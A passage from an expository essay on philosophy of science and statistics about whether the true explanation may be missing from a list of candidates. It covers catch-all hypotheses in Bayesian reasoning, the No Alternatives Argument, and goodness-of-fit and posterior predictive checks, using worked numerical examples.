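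Dellsén answers that "ranking reliably" can mean ranking explanations by how well the evidence supports them or by how close they are to the truth. In the early twentieth century, geologists ranked Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift below the theory that the continents stay put, because the geophysics of the time implied that continents could not move as fast as Wegener's theory required. Their ranking followed the evidence but was wrong, and they reversed it only when the geophysics changed in the middle of the century. Van Fraassen needs to grant only that scientists rank explanations by the evidence, which they can do even when their background theories are false.

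This defeats Lipton's general argument, but background knowledge can still support a particular list if people have checked that knowledge independently. The flatmates can trace every pipe and appliance that carries water into their kitchen, which makes their list of possible leaks as reliable as the inspection. Nineteenth-century biologists could not inspect the possible mechanisms of heredity in this way.

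### Blaming the inference for its inputs

Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that the objection is misguided because it faults an inference for its inputs. A valid deduction can also reach a false conclusion from false premises, and nobody regards that as a defect of deduction. On Schupbach's view, a good inference preserves the quality of good inputs, and a list of explanations that omits the true one is a bad input.

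The missing cheese shows where the comparison with deduction fails. Both premises are true, because the cheese did disappear and the prank is the best of the three explanations considered. But the conclusion that somebody played a prank is still very improbable. Dellsén points out that the three explanations are not premises. The second premise only mentions them, so it can be true when all of them are false.

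Schupbach could insist on judging the inference only in cases where at least one of the listed explanations is true. Dellsén replies that some terrible reasoning would count as good by this standard. Suppose a source has proposed ten hypotheses and experiments have refuted the first nine. If we assume that one of the ten is true, it must be the tenth, so by this standard we should trust a source that has been wrong every time so far. Schupbach is right that ranking the explanations better doesn't help if none of them is true, so people should examine the list before they believe the top-ranked explanation.

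### Waiting until late in the inquiry

Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, would allow the inference only once an inquiry is well advanced. To rule out careless lists of explanations, he first requires a justified belief that the explanation is the best of all those *easily available*, including any that you would think of once you had calmed down, or that a textbook or an expert friend could supply. You would fail this requirement if you shared a flat with two people, found a mess in the kitchen and blamed the one you were angry with, without thinking of the other.

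Even a careful list of explanations can be incomplete. Davey imagines a search for Bigfoot in a large forest whose wildlife is unfamiliar even to experts. The searchers look by day and night, in different seasons and with hidden cameras, but find no sign of it. The best explanation seems to be that Bigfoot isn't there. But the searchers keep coming across things in the forest that surprise them, so it is too early to believe this explanation.

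Davey agrees, but he thinks it is also too early to be justified in believing that this is the *best* easily available explanation. If the searchers discovered other animals with an extraordinary ability to flee, for instance, it would become more plausible that Bigfoot had been avoiding the searchers. In his view, belief is justified only at the end of gathering evidence, when there is reason to expect that more evidence will not change the verdict. Physicists in the 1820s had not reached that point with Fresnel's theory, so they are not a counterexample to Davey's rule.

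But a verdict can also be stable because the right explanation is out of reach. Davey notes that the ancient Greeks had easy access to Ptolemy's explanations of the heavens but none to those of general relativity. Ptolemy's earth-centred system lasted for about fourteen centuries. An astronomer halfway through that period had good reason to expect that it would remain the best easily available explanation, and by Davey's rule could justifiably believe it. Justified beliefs may be false, so the rule may still be a correct account of justification, but it offers little protection against explanations nobody has thought of. Davey also allows that a sceptic about scientific theories can accept the rule and deny that scientists meet its condition in the disputed cases.

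### What a long failed search can show

Dellsén also thinks that an explanation becomes good enough only over time. If H is the best explanation so far, either no better one is possible or there is a better one that nobody has found yet. Confidence that no better one is possible can grow as evidence for H accumulates, because any rival would have to explain all of it. After the eclipse expeditions of 1919, for example, a rival to general relativity had to account for the bending of starlight near the sun. Confidence can also grow as people keep trying and failing to devise a better explanation.

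*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that failing to find an alternative to a theory can raise the theory's probability, even without new data about its subject. The result is about whether the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations, not whether it is true. The proof treats two theories as one if they make the same predictions or differ only in details such as the exact value of a parameter.

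The reasoning has two steps. A long failed search makes it more probable that the theory has few rivals. If it has few rivals, it is more probable that scientists have already hit on an adequate theory. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many rivals there are, the failed search gives no further information about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of rivals is independent of the other things that affect the search, such as the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the scientists.
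3. Having more rivals never makes a failed search more probable, and greater difficulty never makes it less probable.
4. Having more rivals never makes it more probable that the theory is adequate.
5. We are unsure how many rivals there are, and at least some of the possible numbers make a difference both to the search and to the theory's chances.

A small example shows how much the difficulty of the problem matters. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have one rival or nine, exactly one of the competing theories is adequate, and scientists were no better than chance at finding it first. Before the search, the theory's probability of being adequate is 1/2 if it has one rival and 1/10 if it has nine, which averages to 0.30.

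| Difficulty of the problem | Chance that the search fails if there is one rival | Chance that it fails if there are nine | Probability of the theory after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.420 |
| Very hard | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.304 |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.895 | 0.575 | 0.344 |

If the problem is very hard, the search would probably have failed anyway, so its failure is almost no evidence for the theory. In the last row, the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is very hard from 0.50 to 0.66. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their theorem guarantees that the theory gains some probability, but the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for present science may gain more.

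The assumptions can also fail. Someone who is certain that every theory has infinitely many rivals rejects the fifth, though the argument still works for anyone who merely thinks this possible. The second is doubtful in fields with little data. For example, present experiments are far from being able to detect the characteristic effects of string theory, a proposed unified theory of physics. Such a field may be difficult, and its theories may also have many undiscovered rivals, because there is little evidence to exclude them. A failed search for rivals could then count against the theory.

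The first assumption is questionable too. Able scientists are presumably better at finding both adequate theories and rivals. If scientists find no rival, that is some evidence that they are less able than we thought, and so less likely to have found an adequate theory.

Dawid and colleagues suggest judging how many rivals to expect by looking at similar theories in the same research programme. If many of those theories later passed their tests, scientists in that field probably don't overlook many good alternatives. This is sensible, but it depends on which theories count as similar, and they admit they have not formalised the argument.

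A failed search often supports a general idea better than a detailed one. Before the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, particle physicists were confident that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, but they did not particularly trust any one version of it. Dellsén recommends similar caution about the origin of life. The leading explanations differ on whether life began with RNA or one of three other nucleic acids, so he would infer only that it began with some nucleic acid. That is safer than choosing one of the four, though it could still be false if the right explanation is not among them.

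### Judging whether a list is complete

To decide whether a list of explanations probably includes the true one, we need evidence about how people drew up the list as well as evidence about the explanations themselves.

| What to check | Signs that the list is probably complete | Signs that it may not be |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | People with different assumptions searched for a long time, and some of them wanted to find a rival. | One person or group stopped at the first plausible explanation. |
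| Whether the search could have succeeded | The same methods have found the right explanation in similar cases. | The problem may be too hard for anyone at present. |
| What a rival would have to explain | The evidence is varied and precise, so few explanations could fit it. | Many different explanations could fit the evidence. |
| Knowledge of the possible causes | Somebody has identified them by direct inspection. | It comes from theories as doubtful as the explanation itself. |
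| Recent changes to the list | New evidence keeps arriving and nobody has needed a new explanation. | A better explanation has recently taken everyone by surprise. |

An explanation for a kitchen leak can pass all these checks once a plumber has traced the pipes. Fresnel's theory did badly on the last check in 1820 because the theory itself was the surprise, so Brewster's caution was reasonable at the time.

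The most important check is probably whether the search for rival explanations was likely to find one if it existed, because otherwise finding none is uninformative. This can be tested directly in some fields. A hospital could give its doctors old cases in which later tests confirmed the diagnosis, with a list of candidate diagnoses that omits the correct one. If the doctors usually add the missing diagnosis, then a new case in which they add nothing is good evidence that the list is complete. It is almost no evidence if they seldom do.

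## Giving "something else" a probability

Suppose doctors review their hospital's old cases and find that the final diagnosis was missing from the first list of candidates in 5% of them. They could start the next case by giving "something else" a probability of 5% and dividing the other 95% among the listed diagnoses. If the test results then fit every listed diagnosis badly, the probability of "something else" can rise above 5%.

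"Something else" is the catch-all hypothesis. If the candidate set is H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ, and no two of these can be true together, the catch-all C is

C = not (H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ)

Exactly one of the listed hypotheses and C must be true, so their probabilities add up to one even when the list is faulty. Bayes' rule gives C a posterior in the usual way:

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ) + P(C) × P(E | C)]

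The doctors can get the prior, P(C), from their records, but people with a new kind of problem have no such records. The likelihood, P(E | C), is usually harder to find. C stands for all the unlisted explanations, and its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by how probable each would be if C were true. Nobody can calculate that average without knowing what the explanations are.

Ohkubo (2021), in *Revisiting the two predominant statistical problems*, uses general relativity to illustrate the difficulty. To calculate the theory's posterior, physicists would need to know how probable their data are if the theory is false, which depends on every possible rival. They could average over only the known rivals, but the philosopher Branden Fitelson pointed out that a hypothesis that looks too improbable to consider can change the average a great deal. In the food inspector's case, suppose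 contaminated strips make up only 1% of her catch-all, and everything else in it gives five positive strips almost no chance. The catch-all then has a likelihood of about 0.01, which is 31 times that of "careless". If she forgets about contamination, she will put the catch-all's likelihood close to zero.

The likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all is sometimes easy to find. If the only listed hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the likelihood of a positive test is the test's false-positive rate. Researchers can measure that rate by giving the test to many women who are not pregnant and counting the positives. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, takes this example from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush. Physicists can't use this method for the catch-all to general relativity, because they can't sample universes in which the theory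 is false.

### Barnard's challenge to Savage

In *The “catch-all” factor*, an exchange published in 1962, Barnard put the problem to Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics. Barnard argued that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses covers every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. A complete list has to include something that nobody has thought of yet. But then the total that Bayes' rule divides by is unknown, and probability loses its supposed advantage over likelihood.

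Savage replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else" at the bottom. He admitted that its likelihood is particularly vague, but thought that its prior is usually very small and that the method works as long as people can believe this in good faith. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Here "something else" covers the possibility that californium has no melting point, since it might turn straight from a solid into a gas or behave like glass. Savage pointed out that a chemist can still calculate how probable each melting point is *if there is one*, without a prior or a likelihood for the other possibilities.

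This did not satisfy Barnard, who asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads given "something else". Another Bayesian, Dennis Lindley, said that he could reserve a probability of ε for new hypotheses and state everything else conditional on none turning up. Barnard replied that ε might be anything up to one, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". Mathematicians normally use ε for a tiny quantity.

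Barnard also objected that probabilities conditional on different lists of hypotheses are not comparable. Suppose a statistician gives one penny a 1/3 probability of being fair, and later gives another penny the same probability using a different list. One list may be nearly complete while the other omits the true hypothesis, so it could be reasonable to act differently in the two cases.

Savage was right that conditional probabilities are coherent, and they are often all that a chemist needs. But they don't help determine whether californium melts at all. His reply also depends on "something else" being improbable, and someone who doubts the list wants to find out whether it is.

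### A reserve for future theories

Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should give numerical priors only to the hypotheses they had formulated, and keep the catch-all on the list without a number, as a sign of an open mind.

In 1992, John Earman discussed how a new theory should get its prior probability. In the approach he described, scientists "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability and give it to the new theory, leaving the probabilities of the older theories unchanged.

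One of Earman's two doubts about this picture was that the catch-all may run out of probability for new theories. If it starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth theory starts at about 0.01%. Strong evidence can overcome this handicap, as the five positive strips did for contamination.

He also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, because it takes probability only from the catch-all. In his example, which Romanovskiy reports, Einstein's special theory of relativity took probability away from the competing theories of Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham.

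### Leaving the numbers blank

Wenmackers and Romeijn try to keep the reserve while avoiding both of Earman's problems, in an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. They treat a hypothesis as only the probabilities it assigns to the possible evidence, so the catch-all contains every assignment of probabilities that no listed hypothesis makes. Like Shimony, they think it would not be sensible to give the catch-all a definite prior, and they leave its likelihood open too. They describe a "vocal" and a "silent" way of doing this.

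The vocal version uses symbols for the missing numbers. Let *t* be the prior of the catch-all and *x* its likelihood. The inspector's two kitchens now share 1 − *t* instead of 1, so the posterior of "careless" is

[(1 − *t*) × 0.5 × 0.00032] / [(1 − *t*) × 0.5 × 0.00032 + (1 − *t*) × 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + *t* × *x*]

She can't evaluate this without knowing *t* and *x*. She can't even tell whether the five strips raised or lowered the probability of carelessness. But the posterior of "clean" has the same denominator, and its numerator also contains 1 − *t*. When she divides one posterior by the other, *t* and *x* cancel, and "careless" is still 3.2 million times as probable as "clean".

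In the silent version, she adds the condition "if one of the listed hypotheses is true" to every probability and never mentions *t* or *x*. "Careless" still gets 0.9999997, as it would without a catch-all, but this no longer means that the kitchen is almost certainly careless.

When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she splits the old catch-all into this new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* uses the discovery of a new disease as an example. Doctors can now list it by name as a possible cause of their patients' symptoms.) In the vocal version, the split has three steps:

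1. She gives contamination the prior it should have had before the meal, perhaps from records of how often strips go bad. This comes out of *t*, and what remains is the prior of the new catch-all.
2. She works out how probable the old evidence is on the new hypothesis.
3. She compares posteriors, and contamination overtakes carelessness as before, even with a prior of only 0.1%.

She also has to restate the evidence. She had recorded five infected dishes, but if the strips were bad, she saw only five positive strips.

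In the silent version, she has no stated reserve to split, so she doesn't have to start from a prior for contamination. She could choose a posterior for it without taking the five strips into account. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid, in which she uses the silent version while the list of hypotheses is stable, switches to the vocal version to add one, and then switches back.

This partly answers Earman. Since *t* has no definite value, nobody can say that the reserve is running out. A new theory can also overtake the old ones in relative terms, as special relativity did, even though splitting it off from the catch-all takes no probability from them. But Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that the worry about small priors returns once somebody fixes *t*. Their own calculation gives the three hypotheses equal priors, which is possible only if the original catch-all had a prior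 of more than one third, so an inspector who had reserved 1% could not assign those priors. They also don't cover theories that change what scientists could possibly observe, as some revolutions arguably do.

They acknowledge a larger drawback. Their inspector can say what to believe assuming her list contains the truth, but not how probable that assumption is. Open-minded Bayesianism therefore allows the verdict "none of these" without showing when to reach it. The decision to look for a new hypothesis lies outside the model, although they note that it typically follows evidence that was very improbable on every listed hypothesis.

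### Noticing a new possibility

The inspector's discovery is an example of awareness growth, which means considering a possibility for the first time. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) gives the example of someone who has received a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems. This person might realise that the book could be a hardback or a paperback, or that poems could be in prose or verse, which would divide up possibilities already on the list. But someone who has never heard of short stories and then learns about them has found a possibility that was not on the list.

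Many philosophers handle this last case by enlarging the space of possibilities. Before learning about short stories, the person spreads a probability of one over "novel" and "poems", and afterwards spreads it over three genres. De Canson calls a Bayesian orthodox if, among other things, they use a fixed space that covers everything that could be the case. For an orthodox Bayesian, short stories must have been in the space from the start, inside a catch-all.

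Opponents of the catch-all object to it for this reason. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability", and Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could choose a probability for possibilities they know nothing about. As de Canson reconstructs the argument, nobody knows the content of a catch-all, so nobody can tell how the evidence bears on it, and therefore nobody should use one.

De Canson replies that people can know a lot about a catch-all without knowing its contents. If the book is from a friend who loves experimental literature, it is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Physicists who know how many theories their predecessors abandoned have reason to expect that nobody has formulated the true theory.

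She also questions whether catch-alls differ from other hypotheses in this respect. If understanding a hypothesis means being able to list every instance of it, nobody understands "novel" either. If it means being able to recognise an instance, readers do understand "neither a novel nor poetry", because they can recognise such a book. Someone with no physics training who is told that the candidates are supersymmetry, quantum gravity or something else may understand none of the three. Many ordinary hypotheses are also hard to give a probability to, so if that were a reason to drop a hypothesis, Bayesians would have to drop many of those too.

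Romanovskiy had already weakened the physics example by distinguishing the Standard Model of particle physics, which some people understand even if most don't, from the next theory, which nobody knows yet. We don't know how many unlisted theories there are, let alone how simple or plausible each one is. He agrees that the history of science can justify a high prior for the catch-all when the question is what matter is made of, but he doubts that it helps with a narrower question, such as whether syphilis was native to Europe or came from the Americas.

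The examples of the book and the abandoned theories make a convincing case that a catch-all can have a reasonable prior. They help less with the likelihood of a particular experimental result. A long record of abandoned theories suggests that physicists have missed something, but it doesn't show how probable that result would be if the missing theory were true.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a catch-all always belongs on the list. De Canson argues that it does, even if nobody expects to learn of new possibilities. On the orthodox view, anyone who considers "it is a novel or poems" must also consider its negation, which is a catch-all. Romanovskiy thinks that people often take a list for granted and never ask whether it is complete. His example is Liudmila, who expects her partner to take her to an Indonesian, Surinamese or Italian restaurant. She should refuse a bet that would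 cost her everything she owned if she ended up anywhere else. Michael Strevens used bets like this to argue for including a catch-all, but Romanovskiy answers that the offer itself would make her think of other restaurants. Romanovskiy may be right about Liudmila before the offer, but anyone who is wondering whether a list is complete has already thought of "something else" and so needs a catch-all.

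### Trying out numbers on the inspector

Suppose the inspector gives "something else" a prior of 1% before the meal and splits the remaining 99% equally between "clean" and "careless". To calculate its posterior after five positive strips, she has to assume something about its likelihood. Three assumptions are fairly natural:

- **1/32.** If the truth is something else, every pattern of positive and negative strips is equally probable. Five strips can produce 32 patterns, and only one of them is positive throughout.
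- **1/6.** Every *number* of positive strips, from none to five, is equally probable. This is the same as assuming that each strip turns positive independently at some fixed rate, and that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally probable.
- **1.** Whatever else is going on, it was certain to turn all five strips positive.

The table gives the posterior of "something else" on each assumption, with a smaller and a larger prior for comparison.

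| Prior of "something else" | Likelihood 1/32 | Likelihood 1/6 | Likelihood 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16% | 51% | 86% |
| 1% | 66% | 91% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |

With a prior of 1%, "something else" is more probable than not under all three assumptions, so Savage's condition that it should start out improbable doesn't guarantee that the inspector can ignore it. Any likelihood above about 1 in 63 is enough to make it more probable than not, so she doesn't need an exact figure. But the odds in favour of "something else" range from about 2 to 1 to about 63 to 1, depending entirely on which assumption she chooses. With a prior of 0.1%, her choice also determines whether "something else" is more probable than not.

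There is no strong reason to accept any of the three figures. A likelihood of 1 suits contaminated strips, but it is too high for the catch-all as a whole, which also includes strips too old to react to anything. The assumption behind 1/6 leaves out everything that would affect several dishes at once. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that their catch-all is wider, since the inspector must be able to reconsider whether the results are independent. For example, the kitchen might prepare every dish on one chopping board that is dirty one day in five. The likelihood of five positives would then be 0.2, compared with 0.00032 for "careless" as she defined it. So a posterior of 98% for "something else" would not rule out a fault in the kitchen.

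She could avoid inventing a figure by giving the catch-all the average likelihood of the listed hypotheses, a suggestion that Strevens raised and quickly dismissed. In her case this leaves its posterior at exactly 1%. If she weights the average by the priors, no evidence can change the catch-all's probability, because it always predicts the evidence exactly as well as the list does. Its probability could not rise even after a result that the whole list failed to predict, which defeats the purpose of having a catch-all.

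Choosing the assumption before seeing the strips is better, because the result can then lower the probability of "something else" as well as raise it. If only the first of the five strips had turned positive, that probability would have dropped from 1% to about 0.7% on either of the first two assumptions, and to zero on the third. An inspector who waits for the result and then gives "something else" a likelihood of 1 can raise its probability whatever the result is.

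### The search for alien life

The catch-all causes particular trouble when people argue for an exotic explanation by ruling out ordinary ones. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, study this problem in the search for extraterrestrial life. Sufficiently advanced aliens could produce almost any observation and hide from almost any search, so looking for data that aliens could explain is useless. Kipping and Wright recommend looking for data that no known natural process can explain, where "natural" includes life that shares an ancestor with us. Such data could still come from either aliens or an undiscovered natural process.

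Let *u* be the prior probability that an undiscovered natural process is responsible, given that no known process is. Let *S* be the odds, after the evidence, that known processes really do fail. The final odds in favour of aliens are

(1 − *u*) / (*u* + 1/*S*)

Better data can make *S* as large as we like, but the odds never rise above (1 − *u*)/*u*. If *u* is one half, the odds can't exceed 1 to 1. To reach 10 to 1, which many statisticians would call strong evidence, *u* must be below 1/11, or about 9.09%, even if we are certain that every known process fails. If *S* is only 100, *u* must be below about 8.2%. As Kipping and Wright point out, anyone who claims to have found aliens is implicitly claiming that *u* is this low.

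The history of oxygen as a sign of life shows how hard it is to justify a probability for "something else". Astronomers once thought that oxygen could build up without life only on planets outside the habitable zone, where liquid water can't last on the surface. They have since identified several other ways it could happen. Finding oxygen and methane together would be stronger evidence of life, but a dried-out planet with oxygen and a methane-rich moon could look the same from a distance. Astronomers can check for the mechanisms they know about, for instance by looking for the carbon monoxide that should accompany one of them, but they can't check for mechanisms nobody has thought of.

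Unidentified flying objects are a simpler case. Even if a witness never makes a mistake and certainly saw something unidentifiable, *u* is still the probability that an object this witness can't identify has an ordinary explanation. That probability is plainly not close to zero, though it would be lower if the object did something that no known phenomenon can do.

The limit on the odds depends on the strong assumption that the data do not help to distinguish aliens from an undiscovered natural process. If the data were ten times as probable given aliens as given such a process, the odds could reach 10 to 1 even with *u* at one half. But to defend the figure of ten, astronomers would have to know how probable the data are under an undescribed natural process and under unknown alien behaviour. Kipping and Wright are therefore right to recommend searches where scientists have good reason to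 think they already know nearly all the natural possibilities.

### Padding the alternative

People can also misuse the catch-all to make a favoured explanation look better than it is. The blog post *How to Inflate your Bayes Factor with Nothing* (2026) illustrates this with the moon landing. It responds to Lydia McGrew, who argues that we should compare a claim with its whole negation, not only with a rival designed to fit the evidence. If nobody had landed on the moon, there would most probably have been no footage or astronaut interviews. A conspiracy to fake them makes up only a small part of "nobody landed", so the footage is strong evidence against "nobody landed" as a whole.

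The post's calculation uses deliberately artificial numbers:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened | 0.01 | 1 |
| Somebody faked the evidence | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Nothing happened | 0.94 | 0 |

The event has a Bayes factor of 2 compared with fakery alone, because it makes the evidence twice as probable. The negation as a whole has a likelihood of (0.05 × 0.5)/0.99, or about 0.025, so the event's Bayes factor compared with the negation is about 40. The posterior odds are 2.5 to 1 against the event in both comparisons, because including "nothing happened" in the alternative makes the Bayes factor about 20 times as large and the prior odds about 20 times as small.

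McGrew is right that the negation includes "nothing happened", and the figure of 40 correctly measures how far the evidence should move people. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 29%, and so still think that the event probably did not happen. The figure is misleading only if people read it as the odds that the claim is true, or combine it with a prior that they worked out by considering only fakery. The inspector could make the same mistake by filling her catch-all with strips too old to react. Adding more of them makes "careless" look better against "something else", but does not change how probable contaminated strips are relative to "careless".

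## Testing whether an explanation fits without a rival to compare it with

The food inspector could not give "something else" a likelihood without inventing a figure. She could instead ignore the unlisted explanations and ask whether each explanation on her list predicts a result like five positive strips. Statisticians call this a goodness-of-fit test. It measures absolute fit, and if every explanation on a list fails it, the true one is probably missing.

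### Why a low likelihood is not enough

A low likelihood alone doesn't prove that an explanation fits badly, because every long sequence of results is improbable. For example, every exact sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

Laskey's *Conflict and Surprise* (2013, first presented in 1991) discusses this problem for computer systems that reason with probabilities. She answers that "low" has to mean low compared with the other combinations of evidence that might have occurred. One proposal she describes is to count the least probable results as surprising, as long as their probabilities add up to no more than some small total.

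Even this doesn't help with a fair coin, because 100 heads in a row is as probable as any other sequence of 100 flips. It is suspicious because it is the only sequence with 100 heads, whereas about 10²⁹ sequences have exactly 50. To find a misfit, we have to look at a feature of the sequence, such as the number of heads.

### Measuring the distance from the data

A test statistic is a number that summarises one feature of the data. The test has three steps:

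1. Choose the statistic before looking at the data.
2. Work out how much it would vary from one experiment to the next if the explanation were true.
3. See where the observed value falls in that range.

If a coin lands heads with probability *p*, the number of heads in *n* tosses averages *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). About 95% of results fall within two standard deviations of the average.

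Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses we consider are that it lands heads 30% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. The table assumes that exactly half the tosses land heads.

| | 50 heads in 100 tosses | 500 heads in 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Odds for 0.6 over 0.3, from equal priors | 794 to 1 | about 10²⁹ to 1 |
| Distance of the result from the prediction of 0.6 | 2.0 standard deviations | 6.5 standard deviations |
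| Distance of the result from the prediction of 0.3 | 4.4 standard deviations | 13.8 standard deviations |
| Chance of a result at least this far from the prediction, if 0.6 is true | about 4% | about 1 in 9 billion |

The last row gives the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. Many researchers reject a hypothesis when its p-value is below 5%. After 100 tosses, 0.6 is borderline, because the usual approximation gives a p-value of 4.1% but adding up the exact probabilities gives 5.2%. After 1,000 tosses, 0.6 clearly fits badly.

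Pearson's chi-square test extends this to any number of categories. For each category, take the difference between the observed and expected counts, square it and divide by the expected count. The sum is the chi-square statistic. For 0.6 and 100 tosses it is

(50 − 60)²/60 + (50 − 40)²/40 = 4.17

This is the square of 2.04, the unrounded number of standard deviations. A die has six categories, so only five of the counts can vary independently once the total is known. That number is called the degrees of freedom, and it is also the average value of chi-square if the hypothesis about the die is true. A value far above 5 indicates a misfit.

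### Why the least wrong candidate wins

Between 100 and 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 hypothesis became much more probable relative to 0.3 and fitted the data much worse. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give a formula that explains why. For a large number of observations *n*,

posterior of θ ≈ prior of θ × exp(−*n*(*d*(θ) − *d*\*)), up to a constant

Here θ is a candidate, *d*(θ) is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth per observation, and *d*\* is the smallest divergence on the list. The divergence is about 0.020 for 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3. The difference is 0.067, so each toss multiplies the odds for 0.6 against 0.3 by about 1.07 on average, which compounds to a factor of 794 over a hundred tosses.

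Subtracting *d*\* removes any sign of how wrong the best candidate is. The posterior would concentrate on 0.6 in the same way if 0.6 were exactly right. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for a finite list with a single closest candidate, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a version for much larger sets of candidates.

"Closest" has a technical meaning here. Suppose a treatment cures 5% of patients, and the candidates are 0.1% and 12%. Although 0.1% is nearer to 5%, the posterior concentrates on 12%, because a cure rate of 0.1% makes every cure extremely improbable. Gelman and Shalizi warn that the favoured candidate may give inaccurate values for the quantities scientists care about, and may not even make the best predictions.

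### What a test statistic leaves out

Suppose now that "the coin is fair" is on the list, and the coin lands heads 50 times in a row and then tails 50 times in a row. The number of heads is exactly what the hypothesis predicts, so chi-square is zero. But a fair coin should switch between heads and tails about 49.5 times in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 5. This one switched only once, almost ten standard deviations below that. The hypothesis fits very badly, but someone who checks only the number of heads will miss it.

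According to *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016), it is well known that every goodness-of-fit test is poor at detecting small departures from a hypothesis, except departures of a limited number of kinds. *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024) identifies some departures that Pearson's test cannot detect if they shrink at a certain rate as the sample grows. The test then rejects the false hypothesis no more often than it would reject a true one.

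Statisticians can calculate how often a goodness-of-fit test rejects a true hypothesis, but they need a specific alternative to calculate how often it rejects a false one. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) therefore calls the question of which test is best ill-posed when no alternative has been specified.

A test can also be impossible to fail. *Should we doubt the cosmological constant?* (March, Starkman and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. Astronomers use exploding stars to measure the expansion of the universe, but they don't know exactly how much these stars vary in brightness, so they choose the amount of variation that makes chi-square about equal to the degrees of freedom. The standard model then passes the test whether or not it is right.

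### Simulating data from the explanation

Many explanations contain quantities that people have to estimate. "The tosses are independent and the coin has some fixed bias" doesn't say what the bias is. Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks for such cases, which work like this:

1. Use Bayes' rule to get a posterior distribution for the unknown quantities, here the bias.
2. Draw a bias from this distribution and simulate as many tosses as there were in the real experiment.
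3. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare a statistic of the real data with the same statistic in the simulated data.

If a coin lands heads 50 times and then tails 50 times, its estimated bias is close to one half. Simulated sequences of independent tosses with that bias switch between heads and tails about 50 times, but the real sequence switched only once. This is enough to reject independent tosses for every fixed bias, without identifying what produced the sequence.

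The number of heads would be useless for this check. The estimated bias is always close to the observed share of heads, so the simulated data have about as many heads as the real data, whatever the real data are. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, explain that posterior predictive checks tend to fail to detect misfits because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it.

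They recommend fitting the model to one part of the data and testing it on the rest. If we fit the first 50 tosses, we estimate a bias close to 100% heads and expect the last 50 to be almost all heads. They contain no heads, so even the number of heads now reveals the misfit. If we split the tosses at random, the number of heads would probably not reveal it, because each half would contain about as many heads as tails.

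Split checks can also miss a misfit. Li and Huggins consider a model that assumes measurements vary more than they really do. If the statistic is the average of the measurements, the real average falls well inside the range the model predicts, so the simplest split check has almost no chance of rejecting the model, however exaggerated the assumed variation is. Li and Huggins developed a second version that needs more data. Under the assumptions of their proof, its chance of detecting a misfit approaches certainty as the data grow.

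Gelman has used such checks to improve his own models. When he and his colleagues studied how income affects voting in the United States, their first model assumed that the effect was the same in every state. They plotted the model's predictions against survey results, and the two disagreed. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

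### From one explanation to the whole list

The simplest way to test a set of candidate explanations is to test each one and answer "none of these" only if all of them fail. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) makes a similar idea part of a formal theory of learning. In that theory, a learner must use a standard chosen in advance to either identify a hypothesis that describes the observations well enough or rule out every hypothesis in the set. If it rules out every hypothesis, the set is misspecified.

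Adding candidate explanations doesn't increase the risk of wrongly concluding that none fits. Suppose each test rejects a true explanation 5% of the time. If the true explanation is on the list, every explanation can be rejected only if the true one is, so this happens at most 5% of the time. But when the list contains only false explanations, a longer list makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

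### When every explanation fails

With enough data, even an excellent approximation fails a test of fit. Suppose a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. After 1,000 tosses nobody could tell it from a fair coin, but after ten million it will typically have landed heads 10,000 more times than expected of a fair coin, a difference of 6.3 standard deviations. Any standard test would then reject the claim that the coin is fair, although the claim is still accurate enough for deciding who bats first.

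Gelman and Shalizi repeat a saying among statisticians that chi-square is ultimately a measure of sample size. They assume their models are false and test them to find out where the models fail and whether the failures matter. A tiny p-value from a huge sample is therefore a poor reason to answer "none of these" unless the misfit is also large enough to matter.

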